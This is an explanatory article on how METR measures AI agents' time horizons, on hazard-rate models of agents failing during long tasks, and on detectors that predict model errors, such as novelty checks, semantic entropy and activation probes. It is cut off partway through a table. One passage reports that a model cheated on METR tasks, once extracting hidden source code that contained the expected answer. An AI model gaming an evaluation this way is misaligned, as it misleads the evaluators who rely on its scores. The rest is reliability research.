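Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi adds more moves of the same kind, so an experimenter can measure a solution's length by counting moves. Most long jobs that people give to agents can't be measured this way, because debugging a program and training a neural network involve different steps, and two agents may divide the same job differently. METR measures the time a skilled person needs, which puts very different tasks on one scale.

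### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four file names took a person three seconds, writing a program to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and other tasks took up to 30 hours. METR paid experienced professionals to attempt most of the tasks and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. For 21 tasks, it used researchers' estimates.

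Each agent then attempted every task about eight times. METR scored each attempt as a success or a failure and fitted its logistic curve, with steepness β, to the results. The 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. Setting the success rate to 80% gives

80% horizon = h ÷ 4^(1/β)

so the steepness β alone determines the gap between the two horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic axis, so success falls from 80% to 20% as tasks become 16 to 36 times longer. The boundary is therefore a wide zone for the whole set of tasks, although an agent may have a much sharper limit on any one type.

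A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work alone. METR notes that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also depends on which people METR times. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in METR's own software than its maintainers did, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times better.

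### From one hour to a working week

When METR published its first figures in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In August, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts.

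As models improved, their time horizons became harder to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for most of them it had estimated how long humans would take rather than measured it. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

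METR's (2026) estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how METR detected and scored attempts to cheat. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It credits The Information for these figures.

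The same update found weaker performance on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 came closer to METR's standard than models from a year earlier. A horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with a checkable result, and an agent may reach its limit much sooner on other work.

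The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much better established than any single model's horizon.

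Doubling the time a task takes a human may not always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

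### A constant chance of failure

The simplest explanation for the decline is that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task. Ord (2025) proposed this model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, using survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last before they fail.

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Suppose it is always λ per hour. The chance of getting through a short stretch of d hours is then about 1 − λd. A task of t hours contains t ÷ d such stretches, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λd)^(t/d), which approaches e^(−λt) as the stretches get shorter. If h is the length at which this chance is one half, then

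S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and h is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one day completes a one-day task half the time, a two-day task a quarter of the time and a three-day task an eighth of the time. This answers the puzzle of why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. It often can't, because both days have to go well.

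The model predicts every other horizon from the 50% one. For 80% success,

t = h × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.32h

The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the half-life, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a two-hour half-life is therefore 99% reliable only on tasks of less than two minutes.

A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR estimated 15. Ord considered this close enough given the noise, and preferred the exponential curve because it fitted about as well as METR's with one adjustable number instead of two. For GPT-5, the prediction is 44 minutes and the estimate is 25. The 50% horizon is usually four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, more than the predicted 3.1 times. This suggests that the success rate falls earlier than a constant hazard would imply, and then more slowly.

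People's results differed from the constant-hazard model even more. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard would reduce this to 0.4% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at fixing earlier mistakes, or that the data might combine people of different ability.

### Weibull curves and a falling hazard

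The Weibull curve lets the hazard change as a task goes on:

S(t) = exp(−(t ÷ s)^k)

Here s sets the scale of time and k the shape. The hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), so it is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. To find the length at which success is p, take logarithms of both sides:

t = s × (−ln p)^(1/k)

The scale s cancels when one horizon is divided by another, so

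50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon = (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8)^(1/k) ≈ 3.11^(1/k)

| Shape k | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon | Change in hazard when the time into the task doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | none |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | falls by 7% |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | falls by 19% |
| 0.6 | 6.6 | falls by 24% |
| 0.37 | 21 | falls by 35% |

A shape of 0.7 therefore gives a fivefold gap, which is in the middle of METR's range. In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in a blog post, *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the shape was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. With a shape of 0.37 and 50% success at 1.5 hours, success at 12 hours would be 22%, close to the rate in METR's human data.

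Ord revised the earlier view in February 2026, in *Hazard rates for AI agents decline as a task goes on*, concluding that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline". If that were right, an agent that had worked for several hours without a mistake would be less likely to fail in the next minute than one that had just started.

The evidence for a falling hazard is weaker than it looks from the fits, partly because a few odd failures on very short tasks can considerably shorten the estimated 80% horizon. METR showed this in an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6's results.

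### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

The larger problem is that METR's curve compares different tasks. The success rate at two hours comes from one group of tasks and the rate at eight hours from another, so the curve does not show when an agent fails during a single eight-hour task. Tasks of the same length also vary a great deal in difficulty.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within each task.

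| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% |
| 9 hours | 46% | 0.2% | 23% |

Read as a survival curve, the last column shows the agent failing 29% of the time in its first hour but only 9% in its ninth, if it gets that far. No agent in the example becomes less likely to fail as it works. The failure rate appears to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from easy ones.

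Demographers have known about this effect since the 1970s, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote in 2025. In November 2026, Zhao worked out how far it extends. If METR's steepness β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks, each with a constant hazard, can reproduce the whole curve exactly. β is in this range when the 50% horizon is at least four times the 80% horizon. METR's 50% horizon is four to six times its 80% horizon, so constant hazards can explain the gap.

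Zhao then allowed the hazard to change within tasks. In this model, the success rate on a particular task is

exp(−Z × (t ÷ s)^k)

where Z is the task's difficulty and k is the shape of the hazard within a task. The model assumes that Z has the same spread of values at every task length. Some spread of difficulties can then turn any within-task shape k into a given flatter curve for the whole set. A Weibull fit of 0.7 shows only that the within-task shape is at least 0.7. It could be 0.7, with a falling hazard, but it could equally be 1 or 2. More tasks would make the fitted curve more precise without narrowing this range.

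The steepness is also uncertain. METR's two horizons for GPT-5 imply a β of about 0.8, while Zhao's fit to METR's public data gives 1.1. In Zhao's model, a β above 1 would require a rising hazard, so a modest difference in how analysts select and weight the tasks can change whether they conclude that the hazard rises.

### What repeated runs can add

METR ran its agents several times on each task, and those repeats carry information that the average curve lacks. If two runs of a task are independent, the chance that both succeed is the square of the task's success rate:

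[exp(−Z × (t ÷ s)^k)]² = exp(−2Z × (t ÷ s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t ÷ s)^k)

The right-hand side is the success rate of a single run on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaged over all tasks, the curve for two successes is therefore the single-run curve shifted towards shorter tasks, and the size of the shift gives k.

If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and its hazard is constant within tasks, two runs of the same task both succeed half the time when the task is one hour long. That task length is 45 minutes if the hazard falls during the task with a shape parameter of 0.7, and 76 minutes if the hazard rises with a shape parameter of 1.5. The curve of single-run success against task length could be identical in all three cases. The more often repeated runs agree, the more steeply success must decline within a typical task.

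Agents' runs of the same task often have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian found, according to Zhao, that all runs of a task agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría estimated in October 2026 that requiring four successes in a row made the 50% horizon about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter, and a falling hazard with a shape of 0.7 would make it about seven times shorter. In Zhao's model, the measured shift corresponds to a shape of about 1.6, which would mean the hazard rises.

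In Zhao's analysis of METR's two public sets of results, the main tests didn't show a falling hazard for any model. In the larger and newer set, the main estimate excluded a constant hazard in favour of a rising one for nine of the ten models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, the estimate no longer excluded a constant hazard for any of the ten. Runs launched together may also share faults, such as a broken server, which would make their results agree more often and exaggerate the rise. The repeated runs therefore cast doubt on a falling hazard but don't establish a rising one.

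### Recording where a run goes wrong

Treating the curve as a record of what happens during a task means assuming that the first two hours of an eight-hour task are exactly as hard as a two-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. Long tasks may violate it by presenting more files, data and instructions from the start. Success rates would then fall faster than expected from the time humans take, even if the risk of failure stayed constant throughout the task. Even perfect data on the final outcomes of repeated runs usually can't distinguish this from a risk that rises as the agent works.

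Comparing outcomes at the same step in short and long tasks can show whether added length makes the earlier steps harder. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The 24-step version of each chain was identical to the first 24 steps of the 48-step version. The model attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version but only 573 of 800 at the long one, so the additional steps made the earlier ones harder.

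Three more experiments gave the same result. In one, which used gpt-oss-20b, another open model, accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by about 32 percentage points when the chain grew from 48 to 96 steps. Qwen3-8B's losses in accuracy clustered around the point where the short task would have ended. In one experiment, among runs that were correct through step 18, it failed at steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when the chain ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

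Longer chains require longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and lengthening the lists alone lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the first 24 steps by 11.5 points, which was most of the loss. The extra numbers took up only 144 tokens, far less text than usually causes trouble for language models. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for about half the loss.

These experiments can also test whether the hazard rises within a single run, without the prefix assumption. If the hazard were constant, a chain that reached step 24 with probability p would reach step 48 with probability p². In the first experiment, the average success rate at step 48 was about 50 percentage points below the average of p². So on at least some chains, the hazard was higher in the second half.

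The model's error rate returned to that of a short chain when it was given steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24. An agent might also benefit from splitting a long job into parts, provided the result of each part can be verified before the next begins. However, neither model is close to the current best, and arithmetic chains involve no tools. The experiments therefore show that the prefix assumption can fail, but not how often it fails in METR's tasks.

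### Whether mistakes lead to more mistakes

As a task goes on, an agent accumulates a record of its own work, including its mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those mistakes cause others. The researchers gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, they named the words to look up, and the model added the matching numbers to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so errors reflect how well a model carries out steps it already knows how to do.

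Accuracy per turn fell as the turns accumulated, even for models that were almost perfect at the start. The growing length of the conversation or the errors in it could explain this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at the same later turn. Models did somewhat worse late in the conversation even when every earlier answer was correct, so length had an effect of its own. They did worse still as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. One likely reason is that a language model continues the text before it, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

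Larger models could keep going for more turns, but they were still prone to self-conditioning, in which errors in earlier turns make later errors more likely. Reasoning models were largely immune to this, and they could also carry out many more steps in one answer. GPT-5 managed more than 1,000 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, managed 432. Newer models have since replaced both.

Zhao's reasoning models still did worse on longer chains, so resistance to self-conditioning doesn't protect a model from every effect of length. Zhao also cites *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026), which found that combining small independent tasks in one request makes a model less accurate on each. It attributes this to models acting as if they had a limited budget of reasoning to share between the tasks. Zhao's results support this only in part. Qwen3-8B wrote less per step when given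 more independent sums, but more per step on longer chains, where its accuracy still fell.

Self-conditioning affects hazard rates only in certain tasks. If the first error ruins the result, as in Zhao's chains, the errors it leads to don't affect success. If an agent can survive small errors, an early one may raise the risk of a fatal one later. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can prevent this. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that GPT-4 repeated an already failed action in 12 of its 31 failures, while o1, a later reasoning model, did so in 2 of 32. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4, partly because the tasks it failed were harder.

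### How much warning each pattern gives

The shape of the hazard determines whether an operator can use the time spent on a task to estimate the risk ahead. The table compares three agents with a 50% horizon of two hours on tasks of equal difficulty. The first three rows give the chance of failing in the next half-hour of the task if nothing has gone wrong yet.

| | Falling hazard (k = 0.7) | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Rising hazard (k = 1.5) |
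|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 23% | 16% | 8% |
| After 2 hours | 11% | 16% | 24% |
| After 8 hours | 8% | 16% | 41% |
| Success on a four-hour task | 32% | 25% | 14% |

If the hazard rate is constant, an agent eight hours into a task is just as likely to fail in the next half-hour as one that has just begun. Elapsed time therefore can't be used to predict failure, and any useful warning sign has to come from what the agent is doing.

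If the hazard rate falls over the course of a task, the agent is most likely to fail near the start, when an operator has had the least time to notice a problem. Early checks would therefore catch the most failures. Splitting a four-hour task into two separate two-hour tasks would lower the chance of completing all the work from 32% to 25%, because the agent would go through the risky opening period twice.

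If the hazard rises during a run, the same division would raise success from 14% to 25%. A good start would then be poor evidence that the agent will finish, because the risk of failure grows with time. An operator could limit the length of runs or check them more often as they go on.

If a mix of easy and hard tasks produces the apparent fall in the failure rate, an agent that has worked for eight hours without failing is probably on an easy task. Its record is a reason to trust it with the rest of that task, but not with the next one. The most useful warning would identify a hard task before the work starts. A few trial runs could provide that warning, since runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome.

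All these inferences depend on knowing that nothing has gone wrong so far. METR's data record only whether the finished work passed, and an agent may make a fatal mistake in the first ten minutes and continue for hours with no visible sign of it. An operator therefore can't treat the fact that an agent is still running as evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Small uncorrected errors may give earlier warning, at least in models prone to self-conditioning, where they also make further errors more likely.

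The hours in the table are the time a person would need. If an agent works ten times faster than a person, it does half an hour of that work in three minutes, which is too short for an engineer who needs ten minutes to read what the agent has done.

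## Warning signs in inputs, outputs and internal activity

If an agent is as likely to fail in its eighth hour as in its first, how long it has worked does not help predict failure. Researchers have therefore built detectors that use a model's input, the spread of its answers, the activity inside its network and the amount of text it writes.

### Distance from the training data

A novelty detector estimates how different an input is from a model's training data. It can raise an alarm before the model answers, so it offers more lead time than a check on the answer. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, a talk, described methods based on distance and on density. The distance method looks for the most similar training example:

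novelty = smallest distance from the input to any training example

The detector flags an input if this distance exceeds a cut-off. Developers can set the cut-off using familiar inputs held out of training. If 5% of those inputs exceed it, the detector will flag about 5% of familiar inputs in use. The share of unfamiliar inputs it will catch is much harder to estimate, because developers have no examples of what they failed to foresee.

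A detector's result depends on how it measures distance. Comparing photographs pixel by pixel works poorly because moving a striped shirt slightly to one side changes many pixels but not what the picture shows. Detectors usually compare features instead, the numbers that a late layer of a trained network computes from each picture. Pictures of similar things tend to have similar features. But a network learns only the features its training task requires, and these may not separate a new kind of object from the known ones.

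Dietterich illustrated this with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A network learned six categories and then received pictures from the other four. Training had moved the known categories away from the centre of the feature space. Most of the unfamiliar pictures stayed near the centre, where a detector can pick them out, but many others fell inside the clusters of known categories. No cut-off can separate those pictures from the known categories, because the network lacks the features that would distinguish them.

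Larger models trained on far more varied pictures have improved novelty detection considerably. Such a model may never have seen a one-wheeled electric board, but it is more likely to have features that distinguish the board from a bicycle or a pedestrian. Dietterich still concluded that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty. Some hazards also do not appear in the input, because the system lacks the sensor that would register them.

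### When unfamiliar images look more probable

The density method fits a probability model to the training data and calculates

novelty = −log P(input)

where P is the estimated probability density at that input. One would expect strange inputs to have low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019) that the opposite can happen. Models trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of picture they had learned from.

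A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose that each of the d pixel values in the training pictures varies independently around mid-grey, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then

novelty = ½(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) + a constant

where each x is a pixel's difference from mid-grey. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so the first term is typically about 1,536. Halving a picture's contrast divides every square by four and lowers the term to 384. The washed-out picture therefore has a density e¹¹⁵² times higher, although almost no training picture has so little contrast. A plain grey square has the highest density of all.

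Density is measured at a single point, and far more possible pictures have normal contrast than very low contrast. Normal-contrast pictures therefore account for nearly all the probability, even though each has a lower density than the washed-out picture. House-number photographs have less varied pixel values than CIFAR-10 pictures, so they can also have higher densities while accounting for little of the probability.

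An alarm that flags unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones would catch this case. The first term has a standard deviation of about 39 across training pictures, so 384 is about 29 standard deviations below the usual value. But in this simple model, any strange picture with normal contrast gets a normal density.

### Why novelty and difficulty differ

Even a perfect novelty detector would not reliably detect failure. Most detectors would flag the River Crossing puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat as unusual, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it reliably. The version with six pairs and a three-seat boat has no solution, even though it looks like an ordinary textbook puzzle.

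Miller and colleagues' tests of tumour classifiers are another example. Slides from a new hospital were unfamiliar to all the classifiers, but only some failed on them. Whether a model can handle an unfamiliar input depends on what it has learned, which a measure of the input alone doesn't capture.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the model fails on 20 of them and on 45 of the 900 familiar ones. A detector that flagged exactly the unfamiliar inputs would catch 20 of the 65 failures, or 31%, and 80 of its 100 alarms would be for inputs the model handled correctly. Novelty detection is more useful when mistakes are serious enough to justify caution with any unfamiliar input.

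### Near misses and intended operating conditions

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers designed it for, such as motorways in dry weather for a self-driving lorry. Dietterich proposed watching for departures from this domain and for near misses, which can reveal a new way of failing before it causes harm.

Near misses with known hazards are fairly easy to detect. Designers put a safety margin around each hazard. For a self-driving lorry, this might be a minimum distance from other vehicles or a limit on how hard it brakes. They then install sensors that register when the system enters the margin and measure how much room for error remains.

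Other near misses depend on what would otherwise have happened. Suppose a car must stay two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian jumps out of its way. The car records that it kept its distance, although it would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had stood still. To detect this, the system needs a causal model of how people would otherwise have moved. Dietterich offered the problem as a thesis topic, so this kind of detection is more a research proposal than an available tool.

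### The probability of the top answer

A classifier calculates a score z for each category and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of category i = e^(z_i) ÷ sum of e^(z_j) over all categories

The highest probability a classifier assigns to any label is the easiest warning signal to obtain, because the classifier already computes it. A blurred photo of an animal that might be a cat or a dog will often get a low top probability, and a person can then check it.

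A classifier's probabilities must add up to 1 even if none of its categories fits. If the only categories are "cat" and "dog", the classifier must divide all its probability between them when it receives a picture of a lorry. If the scores are 2 and 0, the top probability is 88%. An input twice as far from the dividing line in the same direction gets scores of 4 and 0 and a top probability of 98%. Confidence can therefore increase as inputs move away from the training data.

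In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested how such confidence behaves under distribution shift, using increasingly corrupted photographs among other tests. Calibration worsened along with accuracy as the shift grew, for every method they tried. Good calibration on clean pictures did not reliably carry over to corrupted ones, so a confidence cut-off set in advance can let through more errors than expected. For example, if answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time on clean pictures but 60% of the time on heavily blurred ones, the error rate among those answers rises from 10% to 40%.

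A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a detector can measure how widely the model spreads those probabilities, which is useful for short answers. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) reports that this spread predicted whether answers from Llama 3.1 8B were correct, with an AUROC of 0.805.

Failures are harder to predict in long tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested common uncertainty signals on agents that search for information and write up what they find. The agents' stated confidence separated successes from failures well at the end of the task, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but no signal averaged more than 0.60 halfway through. The paper attributes the difference to agents switching from one line of search to another. An agent may be very uncertain about a path it will later drop, or confident in one that leads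 nowhere, so its uncertainty at that point is only weakly related to the final result.

### Ensembles and disagreement

An ensemble is a group of models that answer the same question. The usual method is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and average their probabilities. On familiar inputs, the training data push the networks towards similar answers. On unfamiliar inputs, their answers depend more on random differences in training, so they are more likely to differ.

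The average alone can't distinguish disagreement from shared doubt. Suppose two networks give "cat" a probability of 95% and two others give it 5%. The average is 50%, the same as if all four had answered 50%. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, separates the two cases:

disagreement = entropy of the average − average entropy of the individual networks

The averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases. The four confident networks have an entropy of 0.29 bits each, so the other 0.71 bits come from disagreement between them. The four doubtful networks have an entropy of 1 bit each, so none comes from disagreement. High disagreement suggests that more training data might settle the question, whereas shared doubt may mean that the picture itself is ambiguous.

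In most of the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles of separately trained models held up best under distribution shift, though the ensembles' calibration also worsened. Training a large language model several times would usually cost too much, so researchers ask one model the same question repeatedly and use random sampling to vary the answers.

### Semantic entropy

Counting different answers is not enough, because a language model can word one answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Their method samples several answers to a question and compares them in pairs. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model. In its simplest form, it then calculates

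semantic entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of answers in one group.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times which city hosted the 1900 Summer Olympics. The correct answer is Paris, and the model words its reply differently each time.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 Paris | 0 bits |
| 6 Paris, 3 London, 1 Athens | 1.30 bits |
| 10 different cities | 3.32 bits |
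| 10 London | 0 bits |

For the second row, the calculation is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.30 bits. If the detector had grouped answers by exact wording, every row would have scored 3.32 bits, and the score would have been useless for distinguishing them.

The last row shows the main limitation. A model that always answers "London" gets the same score as one that always answers "Paris". Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, not mistakes that a model has learned and repeats.

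Agreement can also arise by chance. If a model gives one particular wrong answer 90% of the time, the probability that ten samples all give it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The method raises false alarms when a question has many correct answers, such as a request to name any French city. It also takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer, plus the comparisons.

### Whether errors become more scattered on hard tasks

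How much disagreement can reveal depends on how many of a model's errors are scattered and how many are systematic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains in the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

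For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues scored which of a task's automatic tests the model's code passed. If the code passes a particular test with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p. The bias part is (1 − p)² and the variance part is p(1 − p). Over many tests,

error-incoherence = sum of p(1 − p) ÷ sum of (1 − p)

A model that always passes half of the tests and always fails the rest scores 0, while one that passes every test half the time scores 0.5, though their average success rates are the same. A high score means that most failures are on tests the model passes on other attempts, which is where repeated sampling helps.

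Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all since superseded, with at least 30 samples per question in most experiments. In every setting, errors were more scattered on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of those questions doesn't fully explain this, because even among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning were more scattered than those with shorter reasoning, though about equally accurate.

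The effect of model size was less consistent. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion weights, their errors became less scattered on easy general-knowledge questions and tended to become more scattered on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors at every difficulty. The evidence is therefore stronger for a link between long reasoning and scattered errors than for a general rule that capable models fail unpredictably.

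If the pattern holds for newer models, disagreement should catch a larger share of errors on hard tasks than on easy ones. METR's finding that repeated runs of an agent on one task usually all succeed or all fail doesn't necessarily contradict this, because failed runs can give different answers. Detecting that disagreement requires comparing the answers themselves, not just recording whether each run passed.

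Averaging several answers reduces only variance, the part of the error that differs from one answer to the next. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers per question from o4-mini and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If variance makes up 60% of the total error, averaging ten answers leaves 40% + 6% = 46% of the original error. Agents often can't use this remedy because they can't undo an action in the world and try it again.

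Detecting the systematic part of a model's errors requires a source with different errors, such as a calculator, a test program or another model. Other models may be less independent than they appear. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as models get larger and more capable.

### Probes that read a model's activations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces thousands of numbers called activations. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict something, such as whether the model's answer will be correct.

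Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built one of the simplest probes. They gave a model thousands of trivia questions and recorded its activations at the last token of each question, before it had produced any answer. They then averaged the activations separately for questions that the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly. The probe's weights are the difference between the two averages:

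w = average for correct answers − average for incorrect answers

score = (h − m) · w ÷ length of w

Here h is the list of activations for a new question and m is the midpoint between the two averages. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of (4, 3) for correct answers and (0, 0) for incorrect ones. Then w is (4, 3), its length is 5 and m is (2, 1.5). A new question with activations (3, 1) differs from the midpoint by (1, −0.5), so its score is (1 × 4 − 0.5 × 3) ÷ 5 = 0.5. The positive score places it on the side of the correct answers.

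The probe gave robust results with only about 160 labelled questions and adds almost no computation. But it requires access to the model's activations, which companies that use a model through an API usually don't have.

In Mistral 7B, the correct answers that the probe scored highest included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The probe also gave high scores to some wrong answers, such as 1892 for the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. It may therefore partly detect how well known a subject is. This usually helps predict whether the model has the fact, but it won't catch a confident mistake about a famous person.

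A model's internal activity may contain information that its stated probabilities lack. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* found separate internal features for uncertainty and for being wrong. Suppressing the uncertainty features severely reduced the model's accuracy, while suppressing the features that tracked only errors had no effect on it. These error-only features might help detect systematic mistakes, which repeated sampling misses. But a signal can accompany errors without causing them, so finding one doesn't provide a way to correct them.

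### Whether probes transfer to new tasks

A warning signal is most valuable on tasks its designers did not anticipate, so a probe should work on data unlike its training data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probe on trivia and tested it on other subjects, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The probe transferred fairly well to questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, its AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.60.

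The researchers suggest that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness differently. Their results point to a narrower explanation, because the same probe scored 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums such as 5 plus 2. The failure on GSM8K may have more to do with problems that take several steps, since before the model begins to answer, it has not yet made the mistake that leads to a wrong result.

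Results with reasoning models fit this explanation. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before gpt-oss-20b began to write, whether it would succeed on a maths problem. The model can reason at three levels of effort.

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUROC of linear probe | AUROC from words in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
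| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

As the model reasoned more, it solved more problems, but its remaining failures became harder to predict. At high effort, a more complex probe recovered much of the lost predictive performance, with an AUROC of 0.76, so some of the information was still present in another form. However, that probe did worse than the linear one at medium effort, and its performance fell more than the linear probe's in a related test of predicting success rates.

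The last column shows how much of the signal is available without looking inside the model. On programming problems, the words alone sometimes did as well as the activations. For a 7-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, the words gave an AUROC of 0.83 and the linear probe gave 0.81.

Several studies in 2026 tested transfer more broadly. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) examined probes that read individual neurons associated with false statements, across six subject areas. *TriLens* (2026) converts each layer's activations into probabilities for the next token and measures how spread out those probabilities are. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate successful from failed reasoning on 25 tasks. The table gives average AUROCs, except for the trivia probe, where it gives the range over six models.

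| Probe | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia probe, moved to other facts (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.59–0.88 |
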